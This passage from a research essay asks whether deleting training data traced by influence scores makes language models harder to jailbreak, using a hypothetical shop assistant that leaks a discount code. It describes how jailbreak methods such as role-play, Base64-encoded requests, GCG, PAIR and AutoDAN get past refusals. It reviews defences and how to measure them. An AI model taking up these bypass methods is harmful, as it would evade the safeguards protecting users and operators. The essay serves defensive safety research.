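After this treatment, Llama refused 29.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, up from 4.0%. Circuit breaking, another unlearning method, scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful answers. It raised the refusal rate only to 5.2% and kept the success rate of every attack on unseen requests at 7% or below. The protection therefore doesn't depend on refusing far more harmless requests.

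Unlearning worked less well on requests with many possible harmful answers, such as requests for propaganda, and on subtle harms such as bias. More importantly for the shop, unlearning actively trains the model not to give harmful answers, which deleting training samples can't do.

### From weaker refusals to stronger ones

Training samples can weaken refusal. Xiao and Aranguri traced part of a jailbreak weakness to preference pairs that rewarded harmful answers, and deleting those pairs reduced the weakness. Ordinary data can also weaken refusal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned their undefended models on harmless conversations to make the comparison fair, and warn that this may have made those models less safe. A developer who deleted everything that weakens refusal might have to delete much of the data that makes the assistant useful.

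Even if the deleted samples weaken refusal equally against every jailbreak, the benefits may be unequal. Suppose a batch of bad chats adds 2 to the log-odds of a leak, whatever the attack. With the chats in the data, role-play has log-odds of 1 and an encoded message has log-odds of 4. Deleting the chats has these effects:

| Attack | Log-odds before and after | Leak rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
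| Role-play | 1 → −1 | 73% → 27% |
| Encoded message | 4 → 2 | 98% → 88% |

Deleting the bad chats removes a cause that the role-play prompt and the encoded message share, but the encoded message still works almost every time, so something other than those chats must also help it succeed. A developer who tested only role-play would greatly overestimate the protection.

If the guide prompts all come from the role-play generator, defence against the encoded message may not get even this small improvement.

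### Causes that deletion can't easily reach

The two explanations in *Jailbroken* suggest where such an advantage might come from. One is competing objectives, the clash between following instructions and refusing. To test it, Wei and colleagues gave GPT-4 rules about style that made a refusal awkward to write. When they reversed the rules, the attack failed on every prompt, which suggests that it had worked because the model followed instructions.

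If different jailbreaks do share causes, the samples responsible may include thousands of ordinary examples of a model doing what the user asks. The shop's assistant might leak the code in role-play partly because it has learned to stay in character, perhaps from chats in which it plays a shop elf for children at Christmas. Deleting those chats could make the leak less likely, but it would also make the assistant worse at playing the elf.

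Jailbreaks that exploit mismatched generalisation are even harder to prevent by removing training samples. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could read requests in Base64, a way of encoding data as text, and would answer harmful ones that they refused in plain English. Wei and colleagues think the models learned Base64 in pretraining but probably never saw an encoded request in safety training. The developer could delete Base64 text from the pretraining data so that the model couldn't read these requests, but would have to do the same for every other code, language and unusual format that an attacker might try.

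Wei and colleagues conclude that safety training has to cover as much as the model can do. They argue that simply making models larger won't help and may make mismatched generalisation worse, since larger models learn more skills that safety training misses. The removal loop only removes data, so it doesn't supply the additional safety data they recommend.

Their argument is persuasive but doesn't rule out deletion. They tested their explanations by designing new attacks, but could not retrain GPT-4 or Claude without the suspected samples. The weakness that Xiao and Aranguri studied also looks like a case of competing objectives, because a formatting instruction made the model more likely to answer a harmful request. Deleting preference pairs removed much of this weakness without harming instruction following, so at least some of the conflict between helpfulness and safety came from particular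 bad examples.

### Removing the knowledge itself

So far the aim has been to delete samples that lead a model to comply with harmful requests. A developer can also delete the information needed to answer them. If this keeps the model from learning that information, the wording of the jailbreak should hardly matter.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by filtering pretraining data by topic, without influence scores. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents related to biological threats from some of the datasets. Their filter flagged documents by keyword, and in one version a classifier then reviewed part of the flagged text so that harmless documents could stay. The keyword-only version, which was stricter, removed 8.42% of the documents used in the main stage of pretraining. Filtering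 with the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions used as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. They also scored each possible answer separately, to stop models guessing from the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on this harder version, even when attacked with optimised strings. These models showed no clear loss of unrelated abilities.

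The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over ten times more than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the filtered knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking. This suggests that circuit breaking had left much of the knowledge in the model, while filtering had kept it out.

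Later work supports the general approach. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models as a harmless test case. Filtering individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering whole documents, in line with what Coalson and colleagues found for toxic text. Token filtering also worked better on larger models. In the largest, its effect was equivalent to cutting the compute spent on learning medicine by a factor of 7,000. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures how much computation it takes to restore what filtering removed from protein models.

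Filtering has a serious limit because a model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered questions well when given a passage containing the answer. The shop's developer would face this problem immediately, because the assistant's instructions contain the discount code in every conversation, and deleting training data would not remove it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) predicts the same weakness in its own method, which concentrates unwanted knowledge in particular parameters and then removes them.

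Circuit breaking stopped the models from using the passages, and combining it with filtering gave better protection overall. But none of the combinations withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the answer.

Removing hazardous facts from the training data also withholds them from legitimate users, such as virologists, who may need them. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) therefore keeps hazardous sentences in the data and marks them with a special token. It then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the token is present and refuse when it is absent. This preserves the knowledge for approved users, but the developer again relies on refusal, which a jailbreak may be able to bypass.

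### Knowledge and willingness

Topic filtering has succeeded, but filtering harmful text in general may not make a model harder to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other 2025 studies in which models were pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and other harmful text, then given safety training. The filtered models were sometimes less robust to adversarial prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models from one of these studies. Filtering did not consistently make the models harder to fine-tune for harm, and prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour still worked.

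Those two studies suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies, such as being toxic or trying to comply with a harmful request, but not to precise facts. A fact may appear in only a small share of the training documents, so a filter can remove nearly all the documents that contain it. But a model can learn to comply from almost any example of helpfulness, and it needs no special knowledge to try.

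This is a hypothesis, but it fits the evidence from both kinds of filtering. It counts against the removal loop, which targets willingness. It also suggests that deleting samples just because they are about harmful subjects is risky, since some of them teach the model to refuse.

Rewriting training data shows the opposite pattern. Luo and colleagues changed how often a model refused by rewriting its training responses. O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on filtering by adding biology documents rewritten to contain many falsehoods, but this didn't convincingly help and often raised the models' scores on the questions. They suspect that the false documents taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

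Attribution might do better than a toxicity filter, because it can in principle distinguish a leaked code from a refusal to give it. But it probably doesn't do so reliably, given that Reddy and colleagues' filter removed many examples from safety datasets.

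## How can the defence overfit to one attack generator?

Even if different jailbreaks share causes in the shop's training data, the removal loop may not find those causes. If all the guide prompts come from one attack generator, the samples with the highest influence scores may matter for that generator's attacks and few others. The assistant would then resist the developer's own attacks but still leak the code to attackers who use a different kind of prompt.

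None of the deletion experiments described so far compared guide prompts from different generators, so this explanation is inferred from the influence formula and still needs an experiment to confirm it.

### Why more prompts from one generator don't help

Prompts from the same generator tend to be alike. *AutoRed* (Diao, Mou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the prompts within each of several generators' sets differ in meaning, with higher scores for more variety. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as code, scored 0.29. GCG, which optimises strings of characters, scored 0.47, and AutoRed's hardest prompts scored 0.83.

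The harmful answers may be alike too. If every guide prompt uses role-play to ask for the discount code, most of the leaked replies will be long, in character and about discounts. Training samples that teach such replies can then score highly even if they do little to weaken refusal.

To see why a larger guide set doesn't solve this, split the gradient for guide prompt i into three parts:

∇fᵢ = r + s + eᵢ,

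where r is common to all jailbreaks, s is common to prompts from one generator, and eᵢ is peculiar to one prompt. Averaging over n prompts shrinks the last part by a factor of about √n, if the individual quirks are unrelated. It leaves r and s unchanged. Suppose the three parts have lengths 1, 2 and 5 for a single prompt:

| Guide prompts | Common to all jailbreaks | Particular to the generators | Particular to single prompts |
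|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from one generator | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 from one generator | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 25 from each of four generators | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Even with a hundred times as many prompts from one generator, the generator's style is still twice as strong as the part that all jailbreaks share. Spreading the original 100 prompts over four generators halves the influence of style, if the four styles are unrelated. These lengths are invented, and the real s may be smaller. The unlearning experiments in *From Theft to Bomb-Making* suggest that different jailbreaks lead to similar answers, which would make overfitting less severe.

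### An example with two generators

Suppose generator 1 writes role-play messages and generator 2 writes encoded ones. Three of the shop's training chats help these attacks succeed:

| Chat | Contribution to generator 1 | Contribution to generator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: the assistant leaks a code while playing a character | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| b: the assistant gives a code to a customer who insists | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
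| c: the assistant answers an encoded request for a code | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

We call each total the success pressure behind that generator. A developer who can delete one chat and has guide prompts only from generator 1 will delete chat a. This cuts the pressure behind generator 1 by 0.9/1.7, or 53%, but the pressure behind generator 2 by only 6%. A developer who averages the scores from both generators will delete chat b, which cuts each pressure by 41%.

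The second developer gets a worse result on generator 1, so anyone who tested only on that generator would prefer the first developer's model. (Success pressure isn't an attack success rate. As in the earlier example with log-odds, a large fall in pressure may barely change how often a strong attack works.)

Deletion can also make the other generator more effective. A fourth chat, d, might have the assistant play an elf who refuses to read a coded note. This chat would encourage role-play but also teach the assistant to refuse encoded requests, so its contributions would be 0.95 for generator 1 and −0.3 for generator 2. It would rank first under generator 1. Deleting it would cut the pressure behind generator 1 by 36% but raise the pressure behind generator 2 by 21%.

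All these figures assume that the effects of the chats add up, but some real samples may duplicate others. Suppose that only the strongest chat mattered for each generator, and both pressures started at 0.9. Deleting b would achieve nothing, because a would still support role-play and c would still support encoded messages. Deleting a would reduce the pressure behind generator 1 to 0.7. Averaging over two generators would therefore lead the developer to waste the deletion on b.

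### Repeating the loop

A developer might run the loop several times, attacking each retrained model with the same generator to collect new guide prompts. Suppose the data contains four copies each of chats a, b and c, and the developer deletes one chat per round using generator 1. After the first round, the pressure has fallen by 13% for generator 1 and 1% for generator 2. After four rounds, all the copies of a are gone, and the total falls are 53% for generator 1 and 6% for generator 2. The developer sees steady progress because they attack the model only with generator 1.

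The next four rounds would delete the copies of b, which would help against both generators. But a developer who tests only on generator 1 may think the problem is mostly solved and stop before those rounds.

### Evidence from training on attacks

Several studies have trained models to refuse some kinds of attack and then tested them on others. They are only analogous to deletion, because this training adds examples of refusal rather than removing samples. But they show how well a defence based on one generator can work against others.

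Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 2,000 prompts from AutoRed paired with refusals, mixed with 7,000 ordinary instructions. They then tested it on harder prompts from AutoRed and on three other collections:

| Test prompts | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed's hardest prompts | 70.37% | 0.37% |
| ReNeLLM, which hides requests inside other tasks | 44.55% | 19.35% |
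| CodeChameleon | 2.56% | 3.66% |
| BeaverTails, written by people | 1.57% | 0.14% |

On AutoRed's own prompts, successful attacks fell from 577 of 820 to 3. Diao and colleagues attribute much of this drop to the similar style of the training and test prompts. Training also more than halved ReNeLLM's success rate, so some of the protection transferred. The small rise for CodeChameleon may be noise, and the original model already resisted that attack, so there was little room for improvement.

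AutoRed's prompts had the highest variety scores in the earlier comparison, yet the protection was far stronger against AutoRed than against ReNeLLM. A generator can vary the subject and voice of its prompts widely without covering the ways other attacks work.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence because they tested several defences against the same five attacks. They used a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from an answer to a prompt, to generate 1,000 attack prompts for each harmful request in their training set. They kept the 16 most effective prompts for each request and trained Llama-3-8B to refuse them.

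In a comparison that adjusted for how often the models complied with harmless requests, training on the 16 best prompts gave 78% robustness (the share of requests on which the attack failed). Training on the 16 worst gave 39%, less than the 46% from a single successful prompt per request. The choice of attacks mattered more than their number. This is mildly encouraging for the removal loop, which is guided only by successful jailbreaks. However, the robustness figures seem to come from tests against the same diffusion generator, so they are weak evidence of protection against other generators.

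The main results compare different attacks. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B after four kinds of training. "Internal changes" means the researchers disturbed the model's representation of each prompt during training and taught it to refuse anyway. MixAT combines these changes with written attacks.

| Attack | No added defence | Diffusion prompts | Internal changes | MixAT | Diffusion prompts and internal changes |
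|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised strings (GCG) | 39% | 20% | 4% | 4% | 8% |
| Prompts revised by another model (PAIR) | 30% | 13% | 13% | 3% | 8% |
| Repeated random variations (Best-of-N) | 99% | 88% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Repeated plain requests | 33% | 4% | 0% | 1% | 2% |
| Diffusion prompts | 98% | 23% | 88% | 77% | 32% |
| At least one of the five | 100% | 88% | 88% | 77% | 36% |

Training on diffusion prompts worked well against diffusion attacks but poorly against random variations, and training with internal changes did the reverse. Either defence would look excellent to a developer who tested it only on the attack it handles well, but under each one, 88% of the harmful requests still succeeded with at least one of the five attacks.

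Combining the two reduced that figure to 36%, but the model also became less helpful, complying with 46.4% of the XSTest requests, down from 66.0% before the training. MixAT also combined different kinds of attack but still failed against diffusion prompts 77% of the time, so a mixture doesn't guarantee protection against the kinds of attack it leaves out. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT relies on attacks tailored to a particular model and misses natural-sounding prompts that work on many models.

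### How much does a test on new requests tell us?

A defence can seem to generalise when researchers change the harmful requests but keep the form of the attack. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* reports a test of this kind. Its method rewards a model for answering a jailbreak prompt as it would be likely to answer the plain request. Since the model usually refuses plain harmful requests, it learns to refuse the disguised versions too.

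The defence cut attack success on 100 new requests from 32% to 0% on one model, from 38% to 0% on another and from 36% to 1% on a third. But all the attacks in training and testing used role-play or invented scenarios, and according to the appendix, no other styles, such as ciphers or optimised strings, were included. The result is good evidence that the defence covers new requests in a familiar format, but it doesn't show whether the defence would stop an encoded message.

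Even within that format, the test barely separated consistency training from ordinary fine-tuning on fixed refusals, which scored 0%, 4% and 0%. The difference was clearer when the researchers trained a separate attacker against each defended model. These attackers succeeded on 17%, 12% and 0% of requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but on 0%, 1% and 0% after consistency training. They also started from role-play examples, so this harder test still leaned towards the type of attack used to train the defended models.

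One of the perfect scores for ordinary fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b's, is also misleading. The training damaged the model so badly that its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 90.6% to 6.8%. The model may fail to give harmful answers because it can hardly give a useful answer to anything.

Peng and colleagues found in 2024 that the gap between a filter's performance on familiar and altered attacks depended on the type of filter. After a single example of each attack strategy, a filter that searched for text patterns and a fine-tuned classifier each reduced the success of new prompts from the same strategies more than fifteenfold. On altered versions of the strategies, the text-pattern filter lost much more of its effectiveness than the classifier did.

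Peng and colleagues had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of the observed jailbreaks for each strategy to train their filters on. Producing more imitations greatly improved the classifier. A developer with few successful jailbreaks could enlarge the guide set for the removal loop in the same way. This would reduce the effect of quirks in individual jailbreaks, but not the effect of their shared style, because the imitations copy it.

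### Using several generators

The obvious remedy is to collect guide prompts from several attack families and weight each family equally, so that the generator that produces the most prompts doesn't dominate the average. In the two-generator example, this led the developer to delete b, the chat that helped both attacks.

Success rates may be a poor way to choose the attack families. In *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) took ten kinds of attack, used examples of each to build a defence for Llama-3-8B, and scored each defence. An attack's success rate against the undefended model was only weakly related to the score of the defence built from it, with a rank correlation of 0.215 (1 would mean identical rankings).

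Optimised strings had the highest success rate, 62%, but ranked seventh for defensive value. Role-play never succeeded against the undefended model but ranked second. The removal loop would have left out role-play, because an attack that never succeeds produces no harmful answers to trace.

With only ten attacks, the true correlation could be moderately negative or strongly positive. The rankings also exaggerate some small differences, since the first-place attack scored 0.904 and the seventh scored 0.846. The defence tested also placed examples in the model's prompt without retraining it, so an attack's value for choosing which training samples to delete could be quite different.

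Zhou and colleagues also found that the best individual attacks don't always make the best combination. Two attacks may expose the same weakness, in which case the second adds little, or they may expose different ones. On Ministral-3-8B, they scored each combination mainly on resistance to jailbreaks, with a smaller weight for avoiding over-refusal:

| How they chose the attacks | Score with two attacks | Score with four attacks |
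|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.618 | 0.534 |
| Highest success rates | 0.572 | 0.861 |
| Highest individual value to the defender | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| Search over combinations | 0.854 | 0.940 |

The score without any defence was 0.196. Choosing by success rate did worse than chance with two attacks but quite well with four, so success rates are still of some use. The search did best with both two and four. It can start with the most useful attack and repeatedly add whichever one improves the score most. Choosing four attacks from ten this way takes 34 trials. For the removal loop, each trial would mean computing new scores, deleting samples, retraining the model and testing it. Few developers would have enough compute to do this for a large model.

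Using several generators still leaves out attacks that nobody has invented or thought to include. Averaging over many attack families can also hide a training sample that matters to only one. Holding one generator back for testing would help reveal such gaps. Zhou and colleagues' method helps choose among known attacks, but neither it nor a less prompt-specific guide such as Concept Influence can supply a missing one.

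### Balancing the guide by harm topic

A generator may also succeed on some harmful requests more often than others. For example, 90 of the shop's 100 guide prompts might ask for the discount code and only ten for the date of an unannounced sale. The developer can correct this imbalance by averaging the scores within each topic and then across topics. Each topic then counts for half, so chats that encourage the assistant to reveal the sale date are more likely to rank highly.

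This remedy balances the topics of the requests but not the forms of attack. If all 100 prompts use role-play, the guide will still contain only role-play after the two topics are given equal weight. To balance both, the developer would need successful jailbreaks for every combination of topic and generator. Six topics and four generators make 24 combinations, and some may have no successful attacks. Others may have only one or two, and giving those combinations full weight would make the scores depend heavily on the quirks of a few prompts.

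Imbalance between topics may be the smaller problem. In the image experiments described earlier, a direction computed only from requests about animal cruelty greatly reduced the success of attacks asking for help with financial crimes. The consistency-training results also held for new requests, though these came from the same benchmark as the training requests and may have covered the same broad topics. Neither study deleted training samples, so a developer should still check each topic separately.

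### Attackers that evolve with the defender

A third remedy is to let the attacker change tactics after each round. In the two-generator example, deleting a leaves a pressure of 0.8 behind generator 1 and 1.6 behind generator 2. An attacker who can use both would switch to generator 2, and the developer's next guide prompts would lead to the deletion of c. The table compares this with the alternatives after two deletions:

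| Source of the guide prompts | Chats deleted | Pressure left behind generator 1 | Pressure left behind generator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 both times | a, then b | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average of both generators | b, then a (tied with c) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Whichever generator is stronger | a, then c | 0.7 | 0.7 |

An attacker who can choose between the generators would face a pressure of 0.7 in the last case and 0.9 in the others. The average works better for the first deletion but not for two deletions, because it doesn't reflect which attack has become stronger.

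In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) tried this idea with training instead of deletion. They first taught an attacker model to rewrite harmful requests, using examples of 20 strategies. They then alternated between training the defender to refuse its attacks and training the attacker to get past the improved defender. They also rewarded the defender for answering harmless requests to discourage over-refusal.

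They tested the defended version of Qwen2.5-7B with several attack methods that had played no part in the training:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 25.6% | 13.4% |
| GCG | 43.9% | 11.3% |
| AutoDAN | 47.8% | 24.4% |
| PAIR | 44.4% | 25.3% |
| TAP | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 75.0% | 54.7% |

The defence made every attack less effective, so its protection was not limited to one attacker. But the improvement was uneven, and AutoDAN-Turbo still succeeded more than half the time. Attacks spread over a conversation also remained effective. When Wen and colleagues counted an attack on a request as successful if any of ten strategies worked, the success rate fell only from 94.9% to 85.4%.

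It is less clear how much of the benefit came from letting the attacker evolve. Adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak succeeded 19.8% of the time against the defender trained with an evolving attacker, but 12.7% of the time when the attacker was fixed after its initial training. The defender trained against the fixed attacker was less helpful, complying with 81.2% of the harmless XSTest requests compared with 94.5% for the other defender. On these tests, an evolving attacker improved the balance between safety and helpfulness but did not lower the attack success rate.

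Wen and colleagues also prove that a defender would be safe against every prompt if it always gave the best available response and could always refuse. Real training falls short of this ideal because the defender trains only on the attacker's prompts. As the defender improved, the attacker had more difficulty finding effective attacks, and training stabilised. This could mean that the defender had become robust or that the attacker could no longer generate new kinds of attack.

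Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on its initial training and on the model's capacity. An attacker trained only on role-play might keep inventing better characters without ever sending an encoded message, so the shop's developer would have little reason to delete c. Applying the idea to deletion would also be expensive, because the developer would have to retrain the assistant each time the attacker changed tactics.

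## Could the drop come from chance, retraining or scoring?

Attack success can fall after training samples are removed for reasons other than the removal. The developer may have tested too few prompts, or prompts that succeeded the first time by chance. Retraining itself may have changed which jailbreaks work, or the judge may have scored some answers incorrectly. These effects are large enough to explain some of the published results, but not all.

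### Prompts chosen because they worked

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a jailbreak that works once may fail the next time. Developers collect guide prompts by keeping the ones that succeeded, which favors prompts that happened to work by chance as well as those that work reliably.

Suppose 100 role-play messages each get the discount code out of the shop's assistant half the time. The developer tries each message once and keeps the 50 or so that work, so the kept messages start with an attack success rate of 100%. If the developer sends them again to the same, unchanged assistant, about half will fail, an effect called regression to the mean.

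The effect is smaller when prompts differ in strength, because strong prompts are more likely to be kept. If prompt i works with probability pᵢ, the developer keeps it with probability pᵢ. The expected success rate of the kept prompts on a fresh try is then

Σpᵢ² / Σpᵢ = m + v/m,

where m is the average of the pᵢ and v is their variance. In the shop example all the prompts are equally strong, so v is zero and the rate is just m, or 50%.

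Chang and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which provides more realistic values. For their one-billion-parameter models trained on the study's main dataset, m was 0.49 and v was about 0.12, which gives a fresh success rate of about 73%. So more than a quarter of the prompts kept after one success would fail on the next try, even with no change to the model.

Searching harder for successes makes the problem worse. A prompt that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If a developer then keeps it as a guide prompt, it will usually fail when run again.

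Xiao and Aranguri reduced this problem by sampling 100 answers to each candidate prompt before choosing their guide set. To find each model's most vulnerable prompts, Chang and colleagues chose prompts using half of the model's responses and measured success on the other half, so luck in the first half could not affect the measurement.

Held-out prompts can have the same flaw if the developer keeps only those that jailbroke the original assistant. Their success rate will tend to fall after any retraining, even though they weren't used to choose which training samples to delete.

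### Retraining changes which jailbreaks work

Sampling the old model again shows how much of the drop comes from selection, but not how much comes from retraining. Chang and colleagues designed their study to measure the effect of retraining. They used three base models (models that have had only pretraining) for each of 25 pretraining datasets, which they call recipes. The three models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers then gave two copies of each base model the same safety training, with the samples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models.

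For every model and prompt, they measured the share of responses that were not refusals. They then correlated these rates between pairs of models, adjusting for sampling noise so that two models with identical true rates would have a correlation of 1. The table also shows how often the second model in each pair failed to refuse the tenth of prompts to which the first model was most vulnerable, relative to the first model's rate on those prompts. A "reliable" jailbreak works at least nine times in ten.

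| What differs between the two models | Correlation | Success on the most vulnerable tenth, relative to the first model | Reliable jailbreaks that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the post-training samples | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Pretraining run and recipe | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Two models built on the same base model are vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreaks. Two pretraining runs on the same data produce models with noticeably different weaknesses, and changing the data as well makes little further difference. For all 25 recipes, the correlation was highest between models that shared a base model, lower between separate pretraining runs on the same data, and lowest when the data also differed. The gap between the first two correlations also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and when the researchers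 replaced the safety data with samples from other public datasets.

Reusing the same seed doesn't reproduce a pretraining run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more from its original seed, but small differences in the GPUs' arithmetic made such runs diverge from the first step. Models built on the repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with the original, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds. A developer therefore can't repeat a pretraining run and change only which documents are included.

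### What this means for pretraining data

A developer who deletes documents from the pretraining data has to pretrain the model again. According to these results, the prompts that most often jailbroke the old model would then succeed about 7% less often even if the deletion had no effect, for example 84% of the time instead of 90%. The old jailbreaks would also be a poor way to find the new model's own weaknesses.

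Adding more prompts won't remove this bias if the developer chooses them all because they worked against the old model. Prompts chosen without reference to that model avoid it, although their success rate will still vary from run to run.

The choice of pretraining data seems to affect how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on. Pretraining data recipes explained 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, the base model within each recipe explained 32%, and the order of the post-training samples explained 19%. Removing pretraining samples could therefore improve a model's overall robustness. But the 95% interval for the recipes' share runs from 12% to 70%, and the estimate was only 23% with a different judge.

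A single model also gives an unreliable estimate of a dataset's effect. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked the recipes in the opposite order to the ranking based on all the models 23.4% of the time. A single model's average rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes.

A removal experiment would have the same problem. If the developer pretrains one model with the suspect documents and one without, the standard error of the difference is 3.44 × √2, or about 4.9 points. The fall would have to be nearly ten points to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 95% level. With three pretraining runs on each side, a fall of about 5.5 points would be enough.

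### What this means for post-training data

Removing post-training data is easier to test because the developer can start again from the same base model. Chang and colleagues compared prompts' success rates on pairs of models that differed only in the order of their post-training samples. In only one of 240,825 comparisons did a prompt work at least 90% of the time on one model and at most 10% on the other. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, this happened in about one in 480 comparisons. So if deleting samples from the shop's fine-tuning data turned an almost certain jailbreak into an almost certain failure, a change in sample order would be a very unlikely explanation.

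Reordering the post-training samples changed the most effective attack template in a third of model pairs, but most of these changes were probably between templates with similar success rates. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, reordering reversed their positions only 2.2% of the time, compared with 25.3% for a new pretraining run.

However, the order of the samples can noticeably change the overall refusal rate. Chang and colleagues repeated preference training on OLMo 2 1B with three different orders. Refusal rates varied by up to 6.3 points on WildJailbreak prompts and 7.6 points on a collection of harmless requests that models often refuse. When they repeated training in the same order, the rate changed by no more than 1.6 points on any prompt source.

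By this standard, Luo and colleagues' gains of two to three points over random deletion are small. They kept the data in a fixed order, which should have removed some of the noise, but deleting samples can still change which of the remaining ones the model learns from together.

Xiao and Aranguri's result looks much stronger. Their three random deletions left between 6.7% and 8.2% of answers harmful, while the best targeted deletion left 2.9%, well below that range.

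The seed study may not predict how much retraining would change a large commercial model. Its models had at most one billion parameters, came from one family and went through nearly the same post-training. They also resisted jailbreaks poorly. Repeating the study with larger models would take a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work in which each pretraining run for a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU-hours. The seed study didn't test deletion, so its results indicate how much noise a removal experiment must overcome, but not how much a removal can achieve.

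### How much can 20 or 30 prompts show?

Pan and colleagues tested each retrained model on only 20 or 30 held-out prompts and gave no error ranges. The table adds 95% intervals, using Wilson's method for the individual rates and Newcombe's method for the drops. The last column gives the two-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test, which is the probability of a result at least this unusual if removal made no difference.

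| Test | Harmful answers before removal | Harmful answers after removal | Fall in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ToxicChat | 28 of 30 (79–98%) | 26 of 30 (70–95%) | 7 (−10 to 24) | 0.67 |
| Gemma, ToxicChat | 27 of 30 (74–97%) | 20 of 30 (49–81%) | 23 (2 to 42) | 0.06 |
| Llama, XSTest | 10 of 20 (30–70%) | 1 of 20 (1–24%) | 45 (18 to 65) | 0.003 |
| Gemma, XSTest | 20 of 20 (84–100%) | 3 of 20 (5–36%) | 85 (58 to 95) | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

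The choice of prompts can't plausibly explain the XSTest results. On ToxicChat, the Gemma result is borderline, and the Llama result is compatible with anything from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 10. A test would need a little over 300 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 93.3% to 86.7%.

A test that compared the two models prompt by prompt would make better use of the data, but Pan and colleagues don't report the individual results. The Llama result on ToxicChat still wouldn't be statistically significant. Even if only two prompts changed and both became safer, the p-value would be 0.5. For Gemma, the p-value would be between about 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how many prompts changed in each direction.

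The test sets are also too small to show that attribution beats a good classifier. In every test, the best alternative was to delete the samples WildGuard ranked highest (tied with another classifier in one case). Attribution left fewer harmful answers each time, but by only one, four, two and one prompts, in the order of the table.

Gemma had the largest fall, giving harmful answers to three of the 20 XSTest prompts after removal. A version trained only on harmless UltraChat conversations gave harmful answers to 14. Gemma was therefore safer after removal than a model that had never seen the unsafe samples, which raises a question about what caused the fall.

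The likely reason is that the planted data also included 121 safe responses to unsafe requests, which the model trained on UltraChat alone never saw. Removing the unsafe samples may have allowed these refusals to take effect. If so, the shop could benefit too, because its data also contains refusals. But the safe responses came from the same collection as the test prompts, so the benefit may not extend to other jailbreaks.

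The p-values also don't account for differences between training runs. Each row compares one trained model with one retrained model, and Pan and colleagues report no repeats with other seeds. If retraining happens to make a model more cautious, that change can affect all 20 or 30 answers at once. A shift of six or seven points, like the ones Chang and colleagues saw after reordering, could account for the whole Llama result on ToxicChat but very little of the XSTest results.

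### What the judge counts as a success

An attack success rate also depends on the judge, and Pan and colleagues don't say who or what decided whether an answer was unsafe. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much this can matter in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tried eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests, and scored the results three ways, using a search for common refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was.

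An attack that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase search, 62.7% according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the language model. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping the attacker.

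The judges differ in more than strictness. For an attack based on nested fiction, the success rate was 0% according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the individual answers, so they couldn't measure how often each judge was wrong.

In Chang and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled several hundred responses to jailbreak prompts from their 150 models without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge, WildGuard, classified 55% of the responses as compliance, while the researchers classified 30% that way. WildGuard correctly classified nearly all the real compliance but misclassified many refusals as compliance.

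The size of these errors determines how a real improvement will look. Let a be the true compliance rate, t the share of compliant answers that the judge recognises, and f the share of other answers that it wrongly counts as compliance. Nguyen and colleagues express the reported rate as

reported rate = t·a + f·(1 − a).

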